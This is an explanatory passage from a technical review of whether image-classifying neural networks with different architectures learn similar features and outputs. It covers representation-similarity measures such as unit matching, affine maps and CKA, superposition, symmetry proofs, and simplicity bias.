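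People often could not recognise metamers made from late layers. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, and generally did best on the metamers that people recognised best. This suggests that each network ignores some differences between images that the task does not require it to ignore, and that the ignored differences vary between networks. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, which fits the idea that it moves networks towards common, visible features.

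Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, in *Controversial stimuli* (2020), searched for images that two networks confidently put in different classes, rather than starting from what one network ignores, as metamers do. In the three-pixel example, (0.5, 1, 0) is such an image, with logits of 0.5 and −0.5. Golan and colleagues made these images for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 objects, using models that differed in architecture and in how they learned, then asked people what they saw. Models that had learned what images of each class look like predicted people's answers better than networks that had learned only to assign labels.

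A controversial image doesn't prove that architecture caused the disagreement, since a search could easily find images that two copies of ResNet-50 trained from different seeds classify differently. An effect of architecture would have to appear in the size of the change needed to cause a disagreement. If networks with different architectures differ more than networks that differ only in seed, a smaller change to an ordinary photograph should make them disagree.

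## Whether the internal features are the same

No test of outputs can cover every possible image, so researchers also compare what happens inside networks. If two networks computed the same features and combined them in the same way, they would agree on every image. A feature is any quantity that a hidden layer computes from an image, such as how much vertical edge there is in one corner. If a layer has 500 units and we record each unit's output on 10,000 images, we get a table with 10,000 rows and 500 columns. To compare two networks, researchers have to compare two such tables, whose columns have no common order and may differ in number.

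### Matching single units

The simplest method is to match each unit in one network with the unit in the other whose activations correlate most highly with its own across the same images. There is no reason to expect the seventh unit in one network to correspond to the seventh in another, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves a network's function unchanged.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared individual units across four copies of a convolutional network based on AlexNet, which differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' accuracies on ImageNet ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. In the first layer, correlations between matched units ranged from near 1 to near 0.3, and the other convolutional layers showed a similar spread. On average, units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Li and colleagues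 concluded that the networks share a core of features, and that each also learns some rarer features the others lack.

One-to-one matching may exaggerate the number of unmatched features. When Li and colleagues let each unit be used as a partner only once, some correlations fell sharply. They suggest that one network might represent faces with six units and another with five. The sixth unit would then be paired with an almost unrelated one, even if both networks represented faces equally well.

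These networks all had the same architecture, so their unmatched units show how much features can differ because of the random seed alone. Finding unmatched units between networks with different architectures is therefore not by itself evidence that architecture matters.

### Matching groups of units and whole layers

A layer passes only weighted sums of its units to the next layer, so it may not matter which unit carries which feature. Suppose one network has two units, f and g, and another has the units f + g and g − f. If f and g are uncorrelated and have equal variance, no unit in one network correlates above 0.71 with any unit in the other. But weighted sums of either pair reproduce the other pair exactly.

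Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, based a test on this idea. A group of units X in one network matches a group Y in another if weighted sums of Y's units approximately reproduce every unit in X, and the reverse is also true. If z is the list of a unit's activations over all the images, the condition for each unit in X is

distance from z to the nearest weighted sum of Y's units ≤ ε × length of z

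where ε is the permitted error. To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with every unit in both layers. It removes any unit that the other network's remaining units can't reproduce, and repeats this until no more units drop out.

Wang and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture but different starting weights and found, unexpectedly, that almost all the convolutional layers had very low similarity. This suggests that units don't fail to match just because the networks divide the same features among them differently. But the test is strict. With ε = 0.3, a unit counts as matched only if the group of units it is compared with in the other network reproduces at least 91% of its squared length, so a unit at 85% is treated the same as one with no counterpart.

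Fitting an affine map avoids this threshold. If x is the list of features that one network computes for an image, and y is the other network's list, one looks for a matrix W and a list of constants b such that

y ≈ Wx + b

and measures how much of the variation in y the fit explains. Researchers had already found that the features of Inception, a plain convolutional design related to GoogLeNet, and those of a residual network are close to affine images of each other. McNeely-White, in *Same data, same features*, extended this to ten well-known convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. An affine map of any one network's features approximated the features of any other well. McNeely-White infers that the training set and training strategy may matter more than the choice of convolutional architecture.

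Ten different architectures look alike on this test, although Wang and colleagues found large differences between copies of a single architecture. The two findings are compatible because the tests use different standards, and a good approximation overall can still leave most individual units outside a strict error limit. The similarity result covers only convolutional networks trained on the same photographs, as does the finding of consistent errors by Geirhos and colleagues.

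An exact affine relationship would have a clear consequence for outputs. Suppose the second network's logit is v·y + c, where v is its list of output weights. Substituting y = Wx + b gives

logit = (v·W)x + (v·b + c)

which is a weighted sum of the first network's features plus a constant. The first network could therefore compute the second's function if someone replaced its last layer. That doesn't mean it already does, because training may have given it a different last layer.

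### Centered kernel alignment

The most common measure today is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks relate images to one another. First, subtract from each unit its average activation over all the images. Then, for every pair of images i and j, multiply the activations for image i by those for image j, unit by unit, and add up the results. The sum, K_ij, is large if the network represents the two images similarly. Doing the same for the second network gives L_ij, and

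CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs of images. The result is 1 if the two tables of similarities are proportional to each other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

CKA doesn't change if the units are reordered, the space of activations is rotated or all the activations are multiplied by the same number. It also works on layers with different numbers of units. Unlike an affine fit, it depends on how strongly each feature varies compared with the others. The table applies the three methods to small invented networks, in which f, g and h are uncorrelated features with equal variance.

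| First network's units | Second network's units | Average correlation of matched units | Variance explained by a linear map | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, g | g, f | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| f, g | f + g, g − f | 0.71 | 100% | 1 |
| f, g | 10f, g | 1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| 10f, g | 10f, h | 0.5 | 99% | 0.9999 |

In the third row, the networks have the same features but a CKA of only 0.71, because f has a larger scale in the second network. In the last row, they share only one of their two features, but CKA is almost 1 because f has 100 times the variance of g or h. If the first network's output depended only on g and the second's only on h, their outputs would be unrelated despite the high CKA.

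### Wide and deep networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, used CKA to compare residual networks with different numbers of layers and of units per layer. In the larger networks, a long run of layers had nearly identical representations, which they call the block structure. This structure also appeared after they removed the skip connections. Networks too small to show it on the full training set developed it when trained on fewer images, so it depends on a network's size relative to its data.

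Outside the block structure, layers were fairly similar between networks that had the same architecture but different starting weights. Wide and deep networks without the block structure also resembled each other, and their layers matched by relative depth, so a layer halfway through one network was most like a layer halfway through the other. The layers in the block structure were unique to each network, and differed greatly even when only the starting weights changed.

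This difference may matter less than you would expect from the low scores. In the block structure, most of the variation in the activations lies along a single direction, which passes almost unchanged from layer to layer. CKA then mainly reflects whether the dominant directions of the two networks agree, as in the last row of the table, and agreement in directions with less variation barely affects the score. Nguyen and colleagues also deleted some of these layers from the middle of a network, with little effect on its test accuracy.

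They also compared the networks' outputs. On CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks with 62 layers and 100 networks with 14 layers of twice the width. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable average accuracy but tended to fail on different images. This difference in errors was substantially larger than the difference between two separate groups of 100 deep networks, so it can't be due to the random seed alone.

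On ImageNet, the accuracies of wide and deep networks differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, whereas chance would produce about 50. But the differences were small. The wide networks were more accurate on structures and geological formations (74.9% against 74.6%), and the deep ones on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%). Both got 81.6% on the dog classes. Such effects are visible when averaged over many copies, but they would be hard to detect between two single networks, since two copies of one residual network already disagree on about 16% of ImageNet images.

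The study found that width and depth affect both features and outputs. But it mostly reports these effects separately, and doesn't establish that networks with more similar features also give more similar outputs.

### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. They studied 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. The models also differed in training data and task. They ran each model on 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and recorded the activations just before the output layer.

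For each model, they calculated how similar its activations were for every pair of photographs, then broke this table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension is a list of non-negative weights, one per photograph. For example, one dimension might give high weights to pictures of food. For every two models, they then matched the dimensions one to one. They scored each matched pair by the squared cosine between its two lists of weights, which is 1 if the lists are proportional, and corrected the score for chance agreement. A dimension's "universality" is its average score across all the other models.

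The trained models had an average universality of 0.196. Mahner and colleagues put the controls through the same procedure and scored them against the trained models too.

| Source of the dimensions | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Trained models | 0.196 |
| Networks with random weights | 0.047 |
| Main patterns of variation in the pixels | 0.031 |
| Random noise, with no images or model | 0.030 |

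The trained models share structure that isn't in the raw pixels or in untrained networks. But when Mahner and colleagues compared the untrained networks with one another, they found a universality of 0.223, slightly higher than that of the trained models. Passing the same photographs through untrained layers apparently produces a lot of common structure. Training therefore seems to replace one set of shared dimensions with another.

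About 80% of the most universal dimensions reflected a concept such as animals or food, sometimes together with a visual property such as colour. When people looked at the photographs with the highest weights, they saw no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. The dimensions specific to one model contributed about as much to its table of similarities as the universal ones did, so the models differ in more than minor details.

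Mahner and colleagues then tested which design choices predict a model's average universality. Among 64 models trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs, architecture had no statistically significant effect. It explained an estimated 7% of the variation, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 29%, so a moderate effect remains possible. Model size and ImageNet accuracy had almost no correlation with universality. Six models trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection were no more universal than six similar ones trained on standard ImageNet.

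The training task mattered more in at least one comparison. Among residual networks with the same architecture and training images, average scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 across types of task. Networks trained to recognise objects and scenes scored highest, and the type of task explained about 60% of the variation. The content of the training images may matter too, since a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while models with the same design trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, which still allows for some choices to affect it.

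These tests compare how widely each architecture's dimensions are shared. They can't establish whether two convolutional networks have more in common with each other than with a transformer, because both families could have the same average universality even if each network agreed mainly with others in its family. The tests also lack a baseline comparing networks of the same architecture trained from different random seeds. Repeating the analysis on the same trained model gave a typical agreement of 0.84, far above 0.196, but part of that gap would probably remain between two networks that differed only in seed.

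### Features that share the same units

A layer can represent more features than it has units if each unit responds to several features, which is called superposition. This can work because most features are absent from most images. A unit that responds to both cats and cars causes little confusion if other units respond to only one of them. Two networks could have the same features and still look different because they mix those features differently across their units.

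Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how mixing features within units affects the correlation between matched units. If one network has a separate unit for each of several uncorrelated features, and the other mixes three features equally in each unit, matched units have a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58. If both networks mix two features equally in each unit, but one pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 while the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, the correlation is 0.5.

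They then trained small networks to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units, with each feature present 10% of the time. Two 32-unit networks trained from different seeds both represented nearly all the features but mixed them differently. To undo the mixing, Longon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Matching these new units instead of the original ones gave much higher scores for the 16-unit and 32-unit networks. The score fell for the 8-unit networks, possibly because the two networks had few features in common. Longon and colleagues also report higher scores in the deep layers of ImageNet networks that differed only in seed.

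CKA and linear maps have the same problem, as Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. Suppose two networks have the same n uncorrelated features, and each mixes them at random into m units. Their expected CKA is then roughly

m / (m + n)

With 1,000 features and 100 units, the score is 0.09, although the two networks have exactly the same features. If two networks with 500 units each have 1,000 features each but share only half of them, the same calculation gives about 0.17. The second pair scores higher despite sharing fewer features because its networks compress their features less. Such reversals also appeared in simulations.

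The strict group test that Wang and colleagues used would also fail to detect shared features here, because weighted sums of 100 units can't reproduce a different mixture of 1,000 features. Low scores on any of these measures are therefore weak evidence that two networks have different features. High scores are stronger evidence that the features are similar. For example, if an affine map already relates the features of the ten ImageNet networks closely, superposition can't be hiding much more similarity between them.

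It is less clear how much superposition affects comparisons of full-size networks. Liu, Issa and colleagues tested pairs of pretrained vision models from the DINO family, which learns from images alone, and the CLIP family, which learns to match images with captions. In most cases, they could predict one model's activations better from the second model's sparse-autoencoder features than from the second model's original activations. They consider this consistent with superposition.

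But the procedure may favour that result. The researchers trained the two models' autoencoders together, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's, and gave them twice as many units as the original layer. Both choices should make prediction easier even without superposition. A fairer test would train the autoencoders separately, though autoencoders can find different features even when trained on identical data.

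### The same features with different outputs

Even if two networks have exactly the same features, their outputs depend on how the last layer weights them. Take two digit classifiers with two features each. The first, d, is +1 for a dark background and −1 for a lighter one. The second, s, is +1 for an open stroke and −1 for a closed loop. The classifiers differ only in their last layers:

logit A = 4d + s

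logit B = d + 4s

Unit matching, a linear map and CKA would all give these networks perfect scores. For an ordinary 1, both features are +1 and both logits are 5. For an ordinary 0, both features are −1 and both logits are −5. But network A depends mainly on the shortcut feature d and network B on the shape feature s, so they disagree on a thin 0 with a dark background, which has d = +1 and s = −1. A gives a logit of 3 and classifies it as a 1, while B gives −3 and classifies it as a 0.

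Full-size networks can behave the same way. Park and colleagues froze pretrained networks and trained only a linear classifier on their features. This classifier alone determined whether most answers followed the planted texture.

Braun and colleagues showed that linear networks can produce similar outputs from different internal features. Mao and colleagues found that the predictions of many networks lie in one thin region, but those networks could still have reached their predictions through different features in their hidden layers.

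Ordinary test images can also make different features look identical. Suppose one network computes only d and another only s. The two features are equal on every ordinary digit, so all three methods would give a perfect score. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of background and stroke, the correlation and CKA would both be 0.

The studies of trained vision networks described here mostly used photographs of objects in their usual surroundings, so they may have missed this kind of difference. Researchers could test whether two architectures share a shortcut feature by recording hidden activations on images where the cues conflict, such as birds on the wrong background. They could then compare the networks' outputs on the same images to see whether networks with similar features also use them in the same way.

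## Mathematical reasons for agreement and difference

No one can yet derive a full-size network's input-output mapping mathematically, but theory can explain some of the experimental results. Fully connected networks have a symmetry that convolutional networks lack, so the two must learn different functions on certain tasks. However, networks of every architecture tend to learn simple patterns first when trained by gradient descent, so they are likely to learn some of the same shortcuts.

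### Scrambling the pixels

Suppose someone rearranges the pixels of every training and test image by one fixed rule. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that if a fully connected network is trained by gradient descent from random Gaussian weights, the rearrangement doesn't change the probability of any output for any test image. The probability here is over the random starting weights.

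The proof compares run A, on the original images, with run B, on the scrambled ones. Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights, x an image written as a list of pixel values, and P the matrix that scrambles it. P⁻¹ undoes the scrambling, and it equals the transpose Pᵀ when P only rearranges the pixels.

1. Start run A with first-layer weights W and run B with WP⁻¹, and give both runs the same weights in all later layers. For the scrambled image Px, B's first layer computes WP⁻¹Px = Wx, which is what A's computes for x. The two networks therefore give the same output.
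2. Let δ be the list of derivatives of the error with respect to the values in Wx. A's first-layer gradient is δxᵀ. B has the same δ, so its gradient is δ(Px)ᵀ = δxᵀP⁻¹. With learning rate η, B's new weights are WP⁻¹ − ηδxᵀP⁻¹ = (W − ηδxᵀ)P⁻¹, which is A's new weight matrix times P⁻¹. The later layers receive the same values in both runs and change in the same way, so the match survives every training step.
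3. Multiplying W by P⁻¹ only reorders its columns. If all the entries are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, the reordered matrix is exactly as probable as the original. Run B's starting point is therefore an ordinary random start.

Momentum and weight decay don't affect the argument. With plain gradient descent, it also covers rotations, which mix pixel values instead of only moving them. The Adam optimiser adjusts the step for each weight separately, which breaks the symmetry under rotation but not under scrambling. Random crops of the scrambled images would break both symmetries, because cropping depends on the layout of the image. This may help explain why Mao and colleagues found that flipped and cropped training images moved fully connected networks onto a different path.

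The proof fails at step 1 for a convolutional network because scrambling scatters the pixels under a filter differently at each position, so no rearrangement of the filter's weights can undo it.

### A task that separates the architectures

Li and colleagues used the symmetry to construct a task that is hard for one architecture and easy for the other. Each image is a ring of d pixels, all black except for two white ones. In one class the white pixels are next to each other, and in the other, a single black pixel separates them.

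Swapping pixels 6 and 7 turns a test image with white pixels at positions 5 and 6 into an image of the other class, with white pixels at 5 and 7. If every training image is black at positions 6 and 7, the swap leaves the training set unchanged. By the symmetry, a fully connected network must then give both test images the same probabilities of each answer, although their correct labels differ, so it can do no better than guess. Each training image can break this condition for at most five of the d starting positions. With d/10 training images, the argument therefore still applies to at least half the test images, and the expected error is at least 25%.

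A small convolutional network can solve the task by adding up (w₁xᵢ + w₂xᵢ₋₁)² over all positions i. With both weights equal to 1, the sum is 6 for any adjacent pair and 4 for any separated pair. The last layer only has to set a threshold between 4 and 6, so one example of each class is enough. On a ring of 784 pixels, 10 random examples have a 99.8% chance of including both classes, while the fully connected network still has an expected error of at least 25% after training on 78 examples. If both networks were trained on the same 78 examples, they would almost certainly disagree on a large share of the images, even if both classified all 78 correctly.

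If the fully connected network is wide enough, it can compute anything the convolutional network can by setting unneeded weights to zero and making others equal. It has difficulty because nothing in its training favours that solution over a scrambled version of it.

The gap can be larger for plain gradient descent, which also has the rotation symmetry. Another task is to decide whether the first or second half of a list of random numbers has the larger sum of squares. A fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the list's length, while a suitable convolutional network needs a fixed number. Li and colleagues also tried a similar task on CIFAR-10 photographs, labelling each by which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks again did consistently better.

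Attention can create a similar gap. In a parity task, the label depends on whether the number of 1s among a few relevant digits is odd or even. *Sometimes less is more* cites a proof by Han and Ghoshdastidar that a single attention head can efficiently find the relevant digits but a comparable fully connected network cannot.

Different architectures could still learn the same shortcut. For example, scrambling an image's pixels doesn't change how many of them are black, so the symmetry doesn't make that cue particularly hard for a fully connected network to learn.

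### What average pooling does to noise

The convolutional network in the ring task adds up scores over all positions. The same operation makes different images of static look almost alike. In Liu and colleagues' small convolutional network, the logit is, up to a constant, the average over N positions of a score that depends on a small window. The pixels of static are independent, so the scores at two positions are also independent unless their windows overlap. If each window overlaps at most m windows, counting itself, then

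variance of the logit ≤ (m / N) × largest variance of the score at one position

This holds because the variance of an average is the sum of the covariances of all N² pairs of positions, divided by N², and at most mN of those pairs have overlapping windows.

A rule that counts black pixels and the rule based on average brightness would each give nearly all images of static nearly the same logit. The counting rule has windows of a single pixel, so m is 1. An image of static has about 3.1 black pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. On the scale of the earlier illustration, where a typical 0 had a logit of −5 and typical static about −55, the standard deviation of static's logit is 0.15. Under the brightness rule, static would have a logit of about −42, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

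The guarantee is weaker for larger windows. Three layers of 3-by-3 filters, moved one pixel at a time, produce 7-by-7-pixel windows, each of which overlaps up to 169 windows. On a 28-by-28 image, the logit's standard deviation could then be up to 46% of a single score's, although windows that share only a few pixels will usually add little. On a 224-by-224 image, the limit falls to 6%.

Averaging probably explains why Liu and colleagues' older sampler, which changed random pixels, never got far from a logit of −55. But the position of static's narrow range of logits depends on the trained filters' average score for static, and another network's range could be positive. Pooling can therefore explain why one network puts almost all static in the same class, but not why two networks would put it in the same class as each other.

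ResNet-18 also ends with average pooling, but this argument hardly applies to it on small images. The standard design halves the width of its feature maps five times, which reduces a 28-pixel image to a single position and leaves nothing to average. A common variant for small images keeps a 4-by-4 map, but every window covers the whole image, so all the windows overlap. Pooling therefore doesn't guarantee that the logits of static are close together, though they may still be, because the network combines values from many parts of the image.

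### Why networks learn simple statistics first

The main theoretical reason to expect agreement is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to learn simple predictive patterns over complex ones. Researchers use "simple" in several senses that are not equivalent. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists, among others, functions that vary slowly with the input and functions made of few linear pieces.

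*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) defined simplicity by the statistics of the training images. The simplest statistic is the average image of each class. The next is the covariance, which describes how much pixels vary and which ones vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at a time and capture most information about shape.

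They derived the order for a single unit with a weighted sum w·x and labels y of +1 and −1. If the weights are small and the classes equally common, the first changes to the weights are proportional to

average of y × x = ½ (m₊ − m₋)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average inputs of the two classes. The unit therefore begins by comparing each image with the difference between the class averages. As the weights grow, the variation within each class starts to matter, and the weights turn towards C⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), where C is the within-class covariance. Only later do higher-order statistics change their direction.

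This order favours cues that are large in the input. Suppose the class averages differ by 2 for a shortcut feature and by 1 for the intended cue. The first weights on the shortcut and the intended cue are then in the ratio 2 to 1, so the shortcut contributes four times as much to the difference in logits between the classes. If the shortcut's variance within each class is 8 and the intended cue's is 1, the intended cue is more reliable, and the later weights are in the ratio 0.25 to 1. The unit therefore relies first on the more available cue and then on the more predictive one. If the shortcut already classifies the training images well, however, little error may remain to drive the second stage.

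The derivation doesn't carry over directly to deep networks, so Refinetti and colleagues tested the idea experimentally. They trained networks on artificial substitutes for CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on the real test images. The table gives the number of training steps for which ResNet-18 was as accurate when trained on each substitute as when trained on the real photographs. One pass through the data takes about 390 steps.

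| Substitute training images | What they preserve | Steps with matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from one Gaussian per class | average and covariance | about 50 |
| Images from a simple generative network | also some higher-order statistics | about 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | higher-order statistics more accurately | about 2,000 |

A two-layer fully connected network, the small convolutional network LeNet, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer all went through the same stages. But the fully connected network eventually did better when trained on the Gaussian images than on images from the simple generative network, while the opposite was true of LeNet. The architectures evidently start with the same statistics but later use the more complex ones differently.

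Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. They edited photographs as little as possible to make the averages and covariances of one class match those of another. Early in training, the networks often chose the class whose statistics the edit had copied. ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, did this for over 40% of the edited images after about 1,000 steps, while a network that ignored the edit would have done so for well under 10%. The transformer Swin V2 showed the same pattern, and network size made little difference.

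Belrose and colleagues motivate this order with a Taylor expansion of the expected error L around the average image μ. For an image with one pixel x, it is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½ L″(μ) E[(x − μ)²] + ⅙ L‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³] + …

For pixel values between 0 and 1, higher powers of x − μ are smaller, and the factors ½, ⅙ and so on shrink quickly, so the later terms should matter less at the start of training. This is only a plausibility argument, because training can make the derivatives in those terms large.

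### The same statistic in different architectures

The average images of the digits may explain why Liu and colleagues' networks used different cues. Subtracting the average 0 from the average 1 gives an image that is bright in the centre and dark where the stroke of a 0 lies. It resembles the inverted 0s to which their MLP gave high logits.

A convolutional network with average pooling can't easily use this pattern. If its layers were linear, every filter weight would multiply the average over the whole image, apart from small edge effects. The logit could then depend only on overall brightness or, with the one-hot code, on the share of pixels at each grey level, including black. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that networks start by learning an essentially linear classifier, but did not settle why. If that holds here, darkness would be the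 first useful cue the pooled network learns. The argument is weaker for ResNet-18, because its large windows would let it learn a pattern that depends on position.

A newer theory also treats simplicity as relative to the architecture. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) defines a simple function as one that needs few hidden units, which are neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads depending on the architecture. If two units in a layer have equal weights, they receive equal gradients and stay equal, so a wide network can behave like a narrower one during training. In the cases the theory covers, a network learns the best function it can with one effective unit, stays on a plateau where the error hardly falls, then begins to use another unit.

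Linear networks learn in separate stages because the weights for different distinctions grow exponentially at different rates. Suppose the weights for telling animals from vehicles grow in proportion to e^(2t), and those for telling cats from dogs in proportion to e^t. If both start at 0.001, the second has reached only about 0.03 when the first reaches 1. The detailed analysis assumes very small starting weights and very small training steps, and mostly concerns two-layer networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proved a related bias towards simple weight matrices at the start of training in deeper networks.

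Detecting a texture that repeats across an image may take only one convolutional filter but many fully connected neurons, while detecting a square in a fixed place may take only one such neuron. The theory therefore predicts that architectures will share a shortcut when one cue is simple for all of them, as in the collages of digits and photographs, and will rely on different cues when the simplest cue differs between them.

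The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. With N training examples, a rule's cost is

bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per label caused by its errors

Suppose a learner chooses the rule that minimises the total bits needed to describe the rule and the labels. A shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.2 extra bits per label, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and needs no extra bits. The learner would switch to the intended rule above 4,500 examples. If another architecture can express the intended rule in 500 bits, it would switch above 2,000, so the two would rely on different cues between 2,000 and 4,500 examples. If the shortcut makes no errors, neither would switch. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured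 digits, and the networks changed cues in the predicted order. But the theory describes an ideal learner, and the length of a rule's description depends on the architecture and training method, so it has to be estimated separately for each.

Part of the shared bias may come from components that most image networks have in common. Teney and colleagues optimised activation functions for image classification, starting from ReLU, and the results were smooth variants of ReLU that improved accuracy only slightly. Other activation functions, however, can change which cue a network prefers. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks are biased towards frequent patterns rather than towards simplicity itself, and that the frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple.

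### What skip connections change

The scrambling argument doesn't distinguish plain from residual convolutional networks, which differ mainly in how easily they train. A residual block outputs x + F(x), where F is the function its layers compute, so if all the weights in those layers are zero, the block outputs x unchanged. A plain block with zero weights outputs zero and loses the image.

A plain network can also pass its input along, but it has to learn the weights to do so. With ReLU units, x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so extra channels can carry x past a calculation and add it back at the end. A somewhat wider plain network can therefore compute anything a residual network can. Similarly, a somewhat wider residual block can cancel its own input and act like a plain block. At equal width, the two architectures may not compute exactly the same set of functions, but skip connections don't make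 the set fundamentally different.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explained the effect on training by writing out the blocks. For two blocks,

y = x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

The signal can go through both blocks, either one or neither, which makes four paths. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths. In a network with 54 blocks, over 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all the gradient that reaches the first layer comes from paths that go through fewer than about 20 blocks.

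If each block's own layers multiply the gradient by a single number, 0.1, a plain network with 54 such blocks multiplies it by 10⁻⁵⁴, and the first layer learns nothing. A skip connection adds 1 to each block's factor, so the 54 blocks together multiply the gradient by 1.1⁵⁴, or about 172. About 91% of that total comes from paths that go through the layers of two to eight blocks and skip the rest.

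Veit and colleagues also deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer residual network. Most deletions had no noticeable effect on its CIFAR-10 error, whereas deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG reduced accuracy to chance. The two networks' calculations clearly differ in structure, but this doesn't show that the intact networks compute different functions.

Skip connections may still influence which function a network learns. *SimBa* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning, summarises earlier work in which residual connections, normalisation and ReLU units favoured smoother functions. This would strengthen a bias that plain networks already have, so a residual network would probably differ from a plain one more in how strongly it favours a simple cue than in which cue it favours.

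### Inputs unlike the training data

These arguments constrain a network's behaviour much less on static than on digits. Scrambled static is still static, so the symmetry proof implies that scrambling the training digits shouldn't change the distribution of a fully connected network's logits on static. But the proof doesn't determine whether those logits are positive or negative, or how large they are.

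Two networks that pass through the same simple stage early in training can still treat artificial images differently later. Belrose and colleagues also tested networks on images that had the right averages and covariances for a class but were otherwise as random as possible. Early in training, networks often assigned these images to the intended class. By the end, their accuracy on them had fallen, often below chance, although it fell very little on MNIST, where such images look like real digits.

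The gradient formula from the scrambling proof shows how little training may determine. Without weight decay, each step adds a multiple of δxᵀ to the first-layer weights of a fully connected network. If the starting weights are W₀ and step t uses image x_t, the first layer's response to a new image x is

Wx = W₀x − η Σ_t δ_t (x_t · x)

where x_t · x multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results. If x is bright only where every training image is black, and black has the value 0, all these products are zero. The first layer then responds exactly as it did before training, with whatever random weights the seed gave it.

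Some corner pixels in MNIST are black in every image, so a fully connected network's weights from those pixels are still random after training. Static lights up nearly all of these pixels, and the random weights then add a component to the network's response that varies from seed to seed. A convolutional network applies the same filters to the corners that it trained on strokes elsewhere in the image. The two networks could therefore agree on every digit and still respond to a bright corner in unrelated ways.
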